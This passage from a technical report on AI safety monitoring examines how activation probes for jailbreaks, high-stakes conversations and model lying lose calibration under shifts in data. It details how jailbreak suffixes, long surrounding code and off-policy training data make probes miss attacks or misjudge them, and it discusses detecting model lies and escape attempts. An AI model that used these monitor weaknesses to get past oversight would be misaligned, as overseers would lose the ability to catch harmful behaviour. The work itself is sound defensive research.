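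Tasche studies the same condition under the name sparse joint shift, which also lets the mix of strata change freely. His example is an infection test whose error rates change between two populations but stay the same among people of the same age group and sex. Label shift is a special case of sparse joint shift. If the condition holds for strata defined by topic, it also holds for finer strata defined by both topic and length, though each extra split adds a base rate to estimate. Finding a set of attributes for which the condition holds is still an open problem.

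Teisseyre and Mielniczuk also estimate the new base rates from unlabelled data. They first fit two models to the training data, one that predicts the label from all the inputs and one that predicts it from the stratum alone. Starting from a guess at the new base rates, they use the formula to compute a probability for each unlabelled example, refit the base rates to those probabilities, and repeat.

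They tested the method on the records of 33,166 intensive-care patients. They sampled the training data so that a disease was equally common among patients under and over 60, as someone might balance a probe's training set across topics. In the test data, the disease was more common in the older group by 30, 50 or 70 percentage points. The table shows the logistic regression results for chronic lung disease with a gap of 70 points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of positives and negatives classified correctly, so 0.5 is chance. The error is the average difference between the predicted probabilities and those of a model trained on labelled data from the test population.

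| Correction | Balanced accuracy, 5% ill in training | Error, 5% | Balanced accuracy, 20% ill in training | Error, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| One new base rate, estimated as Saerens and colleagues do | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| One base rate per age group | 0.80 | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.07 |

In the 20% case, correcting for a single base rate left the probabilities further from the benchmark than not correcting at all. Using a separate base rate for each age group removed most of the error in both cases. The advantage was much smaller when the classifier was a neural network. When 5% of the people in the training data were ill, the network's balanced accuracy was 0.62 with separate base rates and 0.60 with a single one.

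These tests show how well the method can work when its assumption holds, because the sampling changed only how common the disease was in each age group. Teisseyre and Mielniczuk leave open how well it works when the assumption is slightly violated. The base rates in the tests also rose, from starting values between 5% and 20%, whereas the base rate for a balanced probe usually falls from 50% to 1% or less.

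### The case for balancing

Balancing makes the training activations less like those in deployment, but it may make the scores more stable. In the two-topic example, topic A is eight times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. Being on topic A therefore adds ln 8, or 2.08, to a request's log-odds, and being on another topic subtracts 1.50. A probe trained on the natural mix can improve its predictions by scoring topic A requests 3.58 higher than others. If attackers later move to other topics, that gap will be wrong. On a balanced set, topic alone doesn't predict whether a request is harmful, so training doesn't reward the gap.

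Yi and colleagues prove that the classifier with the lowest average error on the training distribution can be nearly perfect there and still fail when the correlation between an attribute and the label changes. For example, a hair-colour classifier trained on celebrity photos in which most men have dark hair may misclassify blond men. This is a good reason to balance when the correlation comes from how someone collected the data or is likely to change.

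In a favourable case, balancing gives exactly the stability that prior correction needs. Suppose one number h in the activation is 2 higher for harmful requests and 1 higher on topic A, with normal noise of variance 1. Another number z is 1 on topic A and 0 elsewhere. A theorem by Teisseyre and Mielniczuk covers data of this kind. The log-odds of the best probe trained on a balanced set are

2(h − z) − 2

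Subtracting z removes the topic's effect on h, so within each class the score has the same distribution on both topics. A probe trained on the natural mix would also add the gap of 3.58, which changes the weight on z from −2 to +1.58, so its scores would depend on the topic.

Balancing doesn't guarantee this, because it trains the probe to separate the classes, not to have the same score distribution on every topic. If attackers write blunt requests on topic A and disguised ones elsewhere, a good probe will give higher scores to the harmful requests on topic A. This could produce the true-positive rates of 90% and 60% in the example, and no choice of topic mix would make them equal. A linear probe may also be unable to subtract the topic's effect, for instance if the activations represent harmfulness along different directions in different topics. Balancing topics also doesn't correct for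 other unbalanced attributes, such as length or writing style.

Yi and colleagues therefore add a penalty during training. The penalty is the largest difference in average loss between any two strata within a class, averaged over the classes. When the strata have labels, this requires training examples of every combination of class and stratum, and the smallest group limits the precision of the estimate. Two strata can also have the same average loss but different score distributions, so even a penalty of zero doesn't establish the second exception.

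Even a perfectly stable score does not make one constant right for every topic. Suppose the true-positive rate is 75% and the false-positive rate is 5.5% on all topics. The predicted precision of 12% is correct for the traffic as a whole, but 52% of the flags on topic A are right and only 3% of the flags on other topics are, because the topics have different base rates.

### Matched pairs and hard negatives

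In a set of matched pairs, each positive has its own negative that closely resembles it. For example, "How do I pick the lock on my neighbour's front door?" might be paired with the same question about "my own front door". Each pair is its own stratum. Matched pairs are useful for training because a probe can't use topic, length or tone to separate the positive from the negative.

People who build matched sets often start from the positives and look for negatives to match, which can change the natural mix of the negatives but not of the positives. Matching only on the two topics puts 80% of the negatives on topic A. The true-positive rate of 84% is still correct, but the false-positive rate rises from 1.9% to 8.2%, so prior correction predicts that 9% of flags will be right instead of 31%.

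Matching the details as well causes a more serious problem, because most harmless requests in deployment, such as those for recipes or help with homework, don't resemble any harmful request and so never enter the training set. They are also missing from a set whose only negatives are hard negatives (ones chosen because they resemble positives). In both cases, ordinary negatives make up none of the training set, so no weighting of the training examples can restore them. The correction for each stratum also has no training scores for them to start from.

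Suppose a probe catches 80% of positives and wrongly flags 20% of hard negatives, and hard negatives make up 1% of all negatives in deployment. At a base rate of 1%, prior correction predicts that 3.9% of flags will be right. The true figure depends on a rate the training set can't provide:

| False-positive rate on ordinary negatives | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 73% |
| 5% | 14% |
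| 30% | 2.6% |

A probe trained only on matched pairs learns the direction that separates the two members of a pair. Its training doesn't control where an ordinary negative, such as a recipe, falls along that direction, though many ordinary negatives may well get low scores because they are less like the positives. Measuring the error rate on hard negatives more precisely won't show how ordinary negatives score.

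### What matching makes unrecoverable

Epidemiologists have studied the same problem in case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease (cases) with people who don't (controls). Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, showed that researchers can fit an ordinary logistic regression to case-control data as if they had followed a population forward in time, provided that any strata are reasonably large. If researchers select people by disease status alone, only the intercept changes, as it does when someone drops negatives at random. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the change as ln(p₁/p₀), where the study includes a fraction p₁ of all cases and p₀ of all non-cases.

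Even without matching, the sample alone isn't enough to estimate the population's base rate, but adding summary data about the population can make it possible. *Statistical inference for case-control logistic regression via integrating external summary data* (2024) shows that this works when cases and controls have different average values of the measured features. Suppose harmful requests average 300 words, harmless ones average 100 and all traffic averages 102. The base rate of harmful requests must then be 1%. If the harmless requests are matched to the harmful ones on length, both averages in the training set are 300 and the base rate can't be calculated this way.

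Matching also removes the starting point for each stratum. In the standard model, which *Sparse conditional logistic regression for analyzing large-scale matched data from epidemiological studies* sets out, the log-odds for an example with features u in stratum n are αₙ + β·u. The number αₙ is the stratum's own baseline. Given a pair with features u₁ and u₂ that contains exactly one positive, the probability that the first is the positive is

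1 / (1 + e^(−β·(u₁ − u₂)))

The baseline αₙ cancels because both members of a pair share it. Matched pairs can therefore show how to tell the two members apart, which is usually what an epidemiologist looking for a risk factor wants. But estimating the probability that a single request is harmful also requires αₙ.

Matching also prevents a study from estimating the effect of the matching factor itself. Cologne and Langholz (2007), in *Selecting Controls for Assessing Interaction in Nested Case-control Studies*, discuss a study of breast cancer among Japanese atomic-bomb survivors that matched controls to cases by radiation dose. Such a study can't estimate the effect of radiation after adjusting for the other factors, so researchers have to use an estimate from the full group of survivors, for whom those factors are unknown.

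Cologne and Langholz recommend counter-matching, which selects controls whose exposure differs from the case's and records how many people each control represents. In simulations with three controls per case, counter-matching detected departures from an additive model of risk 94% of the time, compared with 62% for matching and 38% for random selection. Unlike matching, counter-matching also let the researchers estimate the adjusted effect of radiation. Someone building a probe dataset could similarly oversample rare kinds of request and record the sampling rates.

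Matching distorts evaluation as well as training. *Thrombosis after Travel* discusses a study of blood clots that used the patients' partners as controls. Couples tend to travel together, so the controls had travelled more than the population they were meant to represent. Without an adjustment, travel would have looked less dangerous than it was.

Fan, Feng and colleagues (2012), in *Biases introduced by choosing controls to match risk factors of cases*, measured such distortions for biomarkers, using simulations and data from a study to identify critically ill patients. Standard analyses of matched data underestimated how well a biomarker predicted illness on its own and overestimated, by a factor of two to ten, how much it added to the known risk factors. In some cases, matching reversed the ranking of two biomarkers. Matched test sets could cause the same errors for probes, leading a company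 to choose the wrong layer or overestimate how much a probe adds to an existing topic filter.

Janes and Pepe (2008), in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, find that matching is often the most efficient way to sample on known attributes, as long as the analysis adjusts for them. But Fan and colleagues conclude that estimating performance in the population also requires data on how the matching factors are distributed there. For a probe with a base rate of 1%, unlabelled traffic gives a close estimate of the topic mix among negatives, because nearly all traffic is harmless. In the example, 10.7% of traffic is on topic A, compared with 10% of negatives. The topic mix among positives is harder to estimate because it requires a representative sample of positives from deployment.

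## Synthetic and curated prompts compared with real traffic

Stratified balancing and matching change how often each kind of text appears in a training set, but the texts can still come from real traffic. Many training texts are instead attacks written for the purpose by security experts, conversations generated by language models, or instructions from published collections. Even within a narrow group such as harmful security requests, these texts may differ from the ones users send, and reweighting the groups doesn't remove that difference. Prior correction then works only if the probe gives these texts and users' texts similar scores.

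### Harmless prompts from a curated set

Harmless prompts are the easier class to check because any large sample of traffic contains many of them. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) checked this class in *Beyond AUROC*, which tested five jailbreak detectors on four open chat models. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. One detector was a linear probe, a logistic regression trained on the activations of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. The harmless prompts consisted of 300 from Dolly and 300 from Alpaca, two collections of instructions for chat models, and 200 from OR-Bench, a set of difficult harmless prompts.

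To allow 5% false positives, they set the threshold at the score that 5% of 200 other Dolly prompts exceeded. They then applied it to 1,000 harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, 500 each from the ToxicChat and WildChat datasets.

| Chat model | Harmless ToxicChat prompts flagged | Harmless WildChat prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% |
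| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% |

A different base rate can't change a false-positive rate, so the scores of the negatives must differ between Dolly and the two user collections.

At the Dolly threshold, the Llama-2 probe caught 95% of the test attacks. If 1% of requests were jailbreaks, 16% of its flags would be correct at a false-positive rate of 5%, but fewer than 5% would be correct at the higher rate measured on ToxicChat.

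Chance could produce some gap, because the threshold depends on roughly the ten highest scores among 200 prompts and an unlucky draw could set it too low. Tehabsim and colleagues estimate that chance would plausibly produce rates of up to about 9%, using a one-sided 95% bound that assumes Dolly and user prompts have the same score distribution. All eight of the linear probe's rates are above that limit.

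They also set thresholds from ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly sample, and these produced fewer false positives on user prompts than the Dolly thresholds. They ran this control only on MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. But the result should carry over to the linear probe because, for any continuous score, the random error in a threshold's false-positive rate depends on the number of prompts used to set it, not on how the scores are distributed.

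Mislabelled prompts are another possible explanation, since WildChat's harmless labels were assigned automatically. If some of the "harmless" prompts are really attacks, some of the flags are correct. But if the true false-positive rate was 5% and the probe caught every mislabelled attack, between 11% and 22% of the prompts labelled harmless, depending on the model, would have to be attacks. The measured false-positive rates also hardly changed when Tehabsim and colleagues removed prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak.

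A more serious complication is that the probe was also trained on Dolly prompts. The 200 used to set the threshold were new to it, but its training negatives included 300 others from the same collection. Training therefore lowered the scores of Dolly-like prompts, which in turn lowered the threshold. The gap might be smaller for a curated set that the probe hadn't trained on.

It probably wouldn't disappear. One of the other detectors uses no training prompts and measures only how improbable a prompt's words are. With a threshold set on Dolly, it still flagged between 12% and 17% of harmless ToxicChat prompts.

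Dolly supplied only three eighths of the probe's negatives, so the experiment doesn't compare the whole training mix with real traffic. The OR-Bench prompts may well score higher than Dolly prompts, which would bring the whole mix closer to the user collections. Still, the experiment reproduces a common way of testing probes, holding back some examples from a source used in training. A probe can be perfectly calibrated on such examples and still produce several times the expected number of false positives in use.

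Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly. Real prompts from a different product may therefore be a better substitute for an operator's own traffic than curated prompts.

### The cost in missed attacks

Tehabsim and colleagues then set new thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts. This brought the linear probe's false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3% and 6%, but also reduced the share of attacks caught. The table gives that share averaged over twelve kinds of jailbreak.

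| Chat model | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 95% | 71% |
| Llama-3 | 88% | 68% |
| Mistral | 77% | 51% |
| Vicuna | 77% | 40% |

The two columns use the same attacks and scores and differ only in the threshold. On Llama-2, the higher threshold restores the share of correct flags to about 15% at a base rate of 1%, but the probe then misses another 25 of every 100 attacks. With a target of 1% false positives, the probe caught 19% to 42% of attacks, depending on the model.

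Moving the threshold fixes the false-positive rate but not the probabilities. Suppose for illustration that scores are normal with variance 1 in both classes. The Llama-2 figures for Dolly then put the mean score of attacks 3.3 above that of harmless prompts, while the ToxicChat rate gives a gap of only 2.5. In this model, the slope of the log likelihood ratio equals the gap between the means, so the right slope for real traffic is about three quarters of the slope for Dolly. No constant can therefore correct the probabilities at every score, as in example (b), where both means moved.

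### A threshold on text without labels

In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) used a probe to look for activations associated with a model reciting its training data word for word, so that another component could intervene. They set the probe's threshold so that 10% of tokens exceeded it in text from the Pile, a large collection of documents, and then applied the same threshold to other kinds of text.

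| Text | Tokens above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Other text from the Pile | 10.1% |
| UltraChat instructions | 12.7% |
| Long passages (600 tokens) | 11.3% |
| Text with many names | 10.7% |
| GSM8K, a set of maths problems | 5.7% |
| Answers with many numbers | 3.8% |

The threshold kept its intended rate almost exactly on new text from the same source. On other text, the rate rose in some cases and fell in others, so a threshold set on one source can be too strict or too lenient on another. Each figure comes from at least 29,000 tokens, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the larger differences.

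Zhang and colleagues warn that these are not false-positive rates, because nobody has labelled which tokens are memorised. This makes the table much weaker evidence against label shift than the Dolly experiment. The rates could differ even if the score distributions within each class were identical everywhere. For example, a probe that fires on 60% of memorised tokens and 3% of the rest would produce all six rates if the share of memorised tokens ran from about 1% in the number-heavy answers to 17% in UltraChat. Testing this explanation would require labelled tokens.

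### Long prompts and pooling

Real traffic also contains prompts far longer than most training examples. Kramár and colleagues measured how length affects probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of their probes only on short prompts, because including long ones made training 22 times as expensive. Security experts curated the short attack prompts, and the ordinary short prompts came from random user traffic and Gemini's training data.

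Kramár and colleagues made their long test prompts by surrounding short requests with code from public repositories. The ordinary long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They contained coding requests from the short test set, so they differ from those short prompts mainly in the added code. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's threshold on short prompts and kept it fixed for every test set.

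A mean-pooled linear probe, which averages the scores of all the tokens, missed 14% of short attacks and 99% of long ones. Its false-positive rate on ordinary prompts fell from 1% for short prompts to 0.5% for long ones. An operator who monitored only false positives would have seen an improvement as prompts got longer, even though the probe missed almost all the long attacks.

Averaging explains most of this. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 5 and each token of ordinary code scores −1. A request of 20 harmful tokens and 20 ordinary ones averages 2. If the same 20 harmful tokens appear among 900,000 ordinary ones, the average is −0.9999, almost the same as the −1 for ordinary code alone. As the amount of ordinary code grows, the scores of harmful and harmless requests both approach the average for that code, and the likelihood ratio approaches 1.

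These linear probes may be weaker than they needed to be. On other classification tasks, the same training setup gave linear probes a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for logistic regression in earlier work. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to settings chosen for larger probes, but a better fit wouldn't prevent dilution.

Their attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, still missed 88% of long attacks. All the tokens in a prompt share a fixed total weight. If each harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, 20 harmful tokens among 900,000 receive only about 2% of the total.

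Taking the maximum token score prevents dilution, because adding code after an attack can never lower the maximum. But every extra token in a harmless prompt is another chance of a false positive. If each ordinary token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 100 tokens triggers a false positive 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens almost always does. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the true rate rises more slowly with length.

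The table compares several pooling methods. A flag's likelihood ratio is the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate, which measures how much more often the probe flags an attack than an ordinary prompt.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Likelihood ratio, short | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Likelihood ratio, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
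| Linear, mean | 13.7% | 1.05% | 82 | 99.1% | 0.5% | about 2 |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.01% | 88 | 1.7% | 13.6% | 7 |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.4% | 1.9% | 49 | 0% | 44% | 2 |
| Attention within 10-token windows, then maximum | 8.6% | 0.7% | 130 | 3.0% | 1.2% | 79 |
| Attention, long prompts included in training | 9.4% | 0.6% | 150 | 1.3% | 1.2% | 84 |

At a base rate of 1%, a short prompt flagged by the mean-pooled probe has a 45% chance of being an attack. A flagged long prompt has about a 2% chance, although that estimate is rough because the probe flagged only about four of the 812 ordinary long prompts. Prior correction based on short prompts would give 45% for both.

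The window method comes much closer to satisfying the label-shift assumption. It averages over each group of ten neighbouring tokens, which reduces the influence of any one unusual token, and then takes the highest average, so distant code can't dilute the score. The likelihood ratio of a flag still falls from 130 to 79, but a correction that is off by a factor of 1.7 in the odds is far more useful than one off by a factor of 40. Whether a change in prompt length breaks prior correction can therefore depend on how the probe combines tokens.

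The best pooling method also depends on how the evidence is spread through a conversation. McKenzie and colleagues compared six methods for detecting high-stakes conversations. Mean pooling was among the best three, while using only the last token did consistently badly. They suggest that judging the stakes often depends on the whole conversation. Their longest test set averaged about 800 tokens, so averaging would dilute a short signal far less than in a much longer conversation. Dilution still appeared in a handwritten test, where placing instructions for harassing people after a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona reduced the probe's score.

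### Hard negatives and ordinary prompts

Training sets made by experts often include hard negatives, such as a request to explain how a famous data breach happened. The mean-pooled probe of Kramár and colleagues flagged 11% of the short hard negatives and 1% of ordinary short prompts. An operator who estimated the false-positive rate from hard negatives alone would get a figure about eleven times too high for ordinary traffic.

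Dividing by eleven wouldn't solve the problem for other probes. A probe designed by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated search for better programs, flagged 5.4% of hard negatives and 0.1% of ordinary short prompts. A probe that takes the maximum for each of 20 separate scores flagged 6.0% and 1.1%. The two probes have similar false-positive rates on hard negatives, but the second raises about eleven times as many false alarms on ordinary prompts.

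An operator therefore has to measure both rates and weight them by each group's share of traffic, as with any other strata.

### Attacks written for a dataset

It is much harder to find out whether attacks written for a dataset score like real ones. Tehabsim and colleagues took the harmful prompts for training their linear probe from published collections of harmful requests, and their twelve test families were jailbreaks. Only one of those families, with 80 prompts, was collected in the wild. Kramár and colleagues used attacks from experts, language models and published jailbreak methods. Neither experiment measures the true-positive rate on a random sample of the attacks that users send.

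Changing the form of an attack can change its score a great deal. Kramár and colleagues applied known jailbreak techniques, such as adding a suffix, to the short attacks in their test set without changing the underlying requests. The mean-pooled linear probe's miss rate rose from 14% to 70%, while the attention probe's fell from 10% to 2.4%. An operator therefore can't assume that real attackers' disguises will always move scores in the same direction.

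Tehabsim and colleagues isolated the effect of one such suffix by putting 850 different harmful requests into the same jailbreak template, SAA, with a suffix designed to defeat refusals. MTK, with its threshold set on real users' prompts, caught 11% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. Without the suffix, it caught 94% and 97% of the same requests. A true-positive rate estimated from a training set of plain harmful requests would have been far too high for attackers who use this suffix.

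The linear probe also did badly on the original SAA prompts. At the ToxicChat threshold, it caught 47% of them on Mistral, 0.2% on Llama-2 and none on Llama-3 or Vicuna, even though its average over all twelve attack families was between 40% and 71%. That average weights every family equally, but real attacks are unlikely to be spread evenly across families.

Small errors in the threshold can matter more for some attacks than for others. For MTK on Llama-2, the original SAA prompts had nearly identical scores, so lowering the threshold enough to raise the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased the share of these prompts it caught from 11% to 100%. A smooth curve fitted to a varied set of attacks would not show this jump.

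Adding the missing kind of attack to the training data can help, but it may also change how well other attacks are detected. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with prompts in the SAA form. On Llama-3, detection of SAA attacks rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, SAA detection fell slightly, and the average for the other families fell from 47% to 10%. MTK depends more directly on its reference prompts than a linear probe does on its training data, so a probe may be affected less.

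### Ranking real conversations after synthetic training

McKenzie and colleagues provide the best evidence for synthetic data, because they trained probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples and tested them mostly on text that people wrote. GPT-4o first generated pairs of situations in the same field and with the same kinds of people, one with high stakes and one with low stakes. It then wrote a message for each situation, making the two messages as similar as possible. In one pair, a community asks how to stop a chemical plant from polluting the sea, and a teacher asks how to revive interest in a school composting project.

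The test data came from six existing collections, including conversations with chatbots, medical reports and posts about mental health. Five contain natural text, and the sixth is a synthetic set about tool use. GPT-4o also labelled these examples.

The probe's AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic examples and averaged about 0.92 over the six test sets. So a low-stakes example outscored a high-stakes one in about 8% of random pairs, compared with less than 1% on synthetic data. This drop in AUROC shows that the score distributions changed, but the probe is still useful for deciding which conversations to examine first. A simple classifier based on word frequencies, trained on the same synthetic data, did much worse on the real examples, so the probe had learned more than which words signal high stakes.

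In the synthetic data, words such as "crisis" and "emergency" strongly indicated high stakes, while "minor" and "delightful" indicated low stakes. McKenzie and colleagues removed the examples with the most revealing words, but a classifier using only word counts still reached 89% accuracy on the training data. The probe had also learned some of these words. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, and removing the word "emergency" reversed the result.

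Adding variety to synthetic data doesn't necessarily reproduce the variety of real text. McKenzie and colleagues' synthetic messages came in four languages, four lengths, four tones and five styles. Accuracy hardly changed when they trained on one subset and tested on another, such as messages in a different tone. A developer who ran only this test would not have expected the drop in accuracy on real conversations.

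Surface differences between the texts wouldn't have predicted the size of the drop either. The Anthropic chatbot conversations were on average almost three times as long as the synthetic messages and had very different word frequencies, yet the probe's AUROC on them was 0.95. The prompts in Aya Redteaming, a collection of attempts to elicit harmful behaviour, had word frequencies closer to the synthetic data, but the AUROC was lower, at 0.90. Some of that difference may come from the labels. Human reviewers agreed with each other on only 58% of a small Aya sample, compared with 80% for the Anthropic conversations.

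Both AUROC figures were also measured on an easier task than deployment, because McKenzie and colleagues removed examples with ambiguous stakes from the training and test data. Real traffic contains those examples, and a probe will probably rank them less accurately.

### Calibration on the same conversations

Although the probes ranked prompts well, their probabilities consistently underestimated the stakes on most of the test sets, compared with GPT-4o's labels. Prior correction could not have fixed this, because the correction constant would have been close to zero. The test sets were half high-stakes, and the synthetic data, generated in pairs, should have been roughly balanced as well.

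Consistent underestimation suggests that at least one class scored lower on real text than on synthetic text. Fitting normally makes the average prediction match the share of positives in the training data, so if the scores within each class had stayed the same, the average prediction on a balanced test set would also have been about 50%. Poor fitting could still explain some of the error, since a probe may be badly calibrated even on its own training source.

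The errors also differed between test sets. On the mental health posts, the probe gave false alarms on very short messages such as "What's the schedule?" On the tool-use conversations, it missed many high-stakes cases because the stakes depended on where the model was deployed. For example, giving a stock price can be high-stakes if the model supplies trading information for a financial company. A constant that reduced the false alarms in the first set would cause more misses in the second.

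Averaging the AUROC over test sets hides this problem. If every score in one set rose by 3, that set's AUROC wouldn't change, but a single threshold for all six sets would fail. The 43% detection rate at 1% false positives also assumes a threshold that fits the real negatives, and someone with only synthetic data would have had to guess that threshold.

McKenzie and colleagues took a probe trained on synthetic data and continued training it on real examples from the test sources, half of them high-stakes. Thirty-two real examples noticeably raised the average AUROC. Even with 256, starting from the synthetic data gave better results than using the real examples alone. They measured these gains only in AUROC, which reflects how well the probe ranks examples, so it remains unclear whether the extra training also corrected the probabilities.

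## Responses the model did not write

Unlike a jailbreak detector, which reads users' messages, a probe for lying or sabotage reads the model's responses. Developers training one usually have thousands of honest responses and few or no dishonest ones. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) describes this as normal for anyone monitoring advanced AI for rare misalignment. The usual workaround is to write the missing dishonest responses and record the model's activations on them. The LessWrong post *testing few shot coup probes* proposes this for escape attempts, but predicts that the activations will probably differ from those of a model acting on its own.

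### Collecting the activations

A response is off-policy if a person or another model wrote it, and on-policy if the monitored model did. To get activations for an off-policy response, a researcher puts the text where the model's answer would go and runs the model over it. The model still computes probabilities for each next token, but the researcher ignores them and supplies the next token of the prepared text. Researchers call this forced decoding. If the prepared text is only the start of an answer and the model writes the rest, they call that text a prefill.

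Forced decoding doesn't change the activations by itself. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) explain in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* that anyone with the prompt and the response can reconstruct them. A lie the model wrote therefore produces the same activations when a researcher later pastes it after the same prompt.

Off-policy training can therefore break the label-shift assumption only by changing which texts each class contains. A person may write lies that the model would almost never produce and leave out lies that it often produces. The written lies may also differ from the model's own in length and style, and the model's activations may indicate that it didn't write the text.

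### How models process their own text

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) tested whether chat models process their own text differently from other text. Their main measure was entropy, which is low when a model is confident about the next token. It is 0 if one token gets all the probability and 0.69 nats (the natural logarithm of 2) if two tokens get half each.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median next-token entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 on web pages. The second figure is about as uncertain as an even choice among six tokens. The web pages also differed from the answers in format and kind of text, so a second comparison used only chat answers. Llama and four other chat models (Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B) answered the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?", and each model then read all five sets of answers.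 Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, which couldn't result from one model writing unusually predictable text.

Asvin G. and Lindsey report that a model's entropy on its own text was a third to a quarter of its entropy on other text. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. It was absent from the base version of Llama, which was trained only to predict text, not to act as an assistant. In OLMo-3, a 32-billion-parameter model with public checkpoints from each stage of training, the gap first appeared after supervised fine-tuning, and only for text in the assistant's turn. Later stages extended it to text in the user's turn and text with no chat format.

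Part of the explanation seems to be surprise, which is high when the token that arrives had a low predicted probability. Asvin G. and Lindsey appended single tokens of varying probability to a fixed context and measured the entropy of the next prediction. With H for the entropy before the token, ΔH for the change and S for the token's surprise, the results roughly fitted a line:

ΔH / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β

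The slope a was similar in every condition, so tokens more surprising than expected raised entropy in all of them. The intercept β was close to zero on web text and strongly negative in chat format, where entropy fell even after tokens exactly as surprising as expected. Shifting the activations in the direction associated with higher surprise also raised entropy, which is evidence that this internal signal affects the model's predictions. A linear probe can pick up such a signal even if its developer doesn't intend it to.

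Asvin G. and Lindsey grouped Llama's activations by surprise or entropy and found the directions along which the group averages varied. They did this for conversations containing Llama's own replies and for conversations containing replies from Qwen-2.5-3B, a much smaller model. The two sets of directions were nearly perpendicular, so a linear probe for surprise trained on Qwen's replies might detect very little in Llama's. If directions for lying differed as much, training lie probes off-policy would be close to useless, but these experiments measured only surprise and entropy.

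### What a prefill changes

Asvin G. and Lindsey studied prefills by pairing open-ended prompts with specific ones, such as "Think of a food" with "Describe haggis", and beginning the answer to both with "Haggis is". The prefill came from Llama's own answer to the specific prompt, so it was on-policy after that prompt and off-policy after the open-ended one. In all eight pairs, Llama's entropy over roughly the next 300 tokens was higher after the open-ended prompt. In the base model, entropy was lower after the open-ended prompt, perhaps because the prefill narrowed down a topic that the prompt had left open.

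The chat model seems to select a topic before it writes anything. Across 50 answers to each open-ended prompt, its topics varied much less than the base model's. A prefill about haggis therefore conflicts with whatever food the model was about to name.

Llama could sometimes report a prefill as well. The system prompt gave a 50% chance that researchers had written the start of the answer and included an instruction to end with a verdict. Llama reliably detected prefills of 4 to 15 tokens in five of the eight topics, giving the "prefilled" verdict a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. Asvin G. and Lindsey then replaced the stored internal values for the open-ended question with those for the specific one, leaving the answer unchanged. The probability dropped below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth. The reverse experiment, which made the stored question conflict with an answer the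 model had written freely, produced false reports of a prefill in all eight topics for at least one timing of the swap.

The swap worked even after the answer was complete, just before the model assessed it, and its effect didn't pass through the surprise and entropy directions. The model apparently compares the question and answer only when it has to judge the answer. A probe that reads activations on the answer tokens may therefore miss that comparison, whereas the surprise signal is present at every token.

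Asvin G. and Lindsey warn that a model does not behave naturally after a prefill, which complicates using prefills in training, evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures). A response that starts with a prefilled lie and continues in the model's own words may therefore still differ from a spontaneous lie. They also stress that their prompts were simple, some experiments used only Llama, and the models they tested were well behind the frontier. They didn't test agents, whose contexts mix the model's own text with files and tool outputs.

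### When both classes are off-policy

Suppose a developer trains a probe on honest and dishonest answers from another model, and the probe scores every answer 2 points higher when the monitored model didn't write it. In deployment, the monitored model writes all the answers, so every score is 2 points lower. A lie that would have scored 3 scores 1, and an honest answer that would have scored −1 scores −3. The ranking and the AUROC stay the same.

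Prior correction gives the wrong probabilities here. At a base rate of 1%, it turns a score of 1 into a probability of 2.7%. The true probability is 17%, because answers that score 1 in deployment are like those that scored 3 in training. Adding 2 to all the log-odds fixes the error, as in the earlier example where both normal distributions moved by the same amount.

A constant can correct the shift in probe scores only if both classes shift by the same amount. In text it did not write, a model that usually tells the truth may assign lower probability to lies than to truths. Part of the gap between the classes in training then comes from this difference in probability, and that part may shrink when the model writes its own lies, because those are presumably less improbable. If it shrinks, the AUROC also falls, and adding a constant to the scores does not restore it.

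Training a probe on off-policy text is less of a concern if the probe will also be used on off-policy text. For example, *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, suggests that an overseer could ask a model whether its earlier answers were honest, insert "yes" as its answer, and check whether a lie detector responds to that "yes". FAR.AI considers it an open question whether such off-policy detectors are practical.

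### When only the positives are off-policy

If the honest answers in a training set come from the model's own traffic and the lies come from another author, the probe can learn to detect the author. The traffic is still useful because it supplies many honest answers, which serve as negatives. In Tyagi and Heimersheim's tests on spam and honesty detection, when only one to ten positives were available, training with many negatives worked better on average than training on a balanced set.

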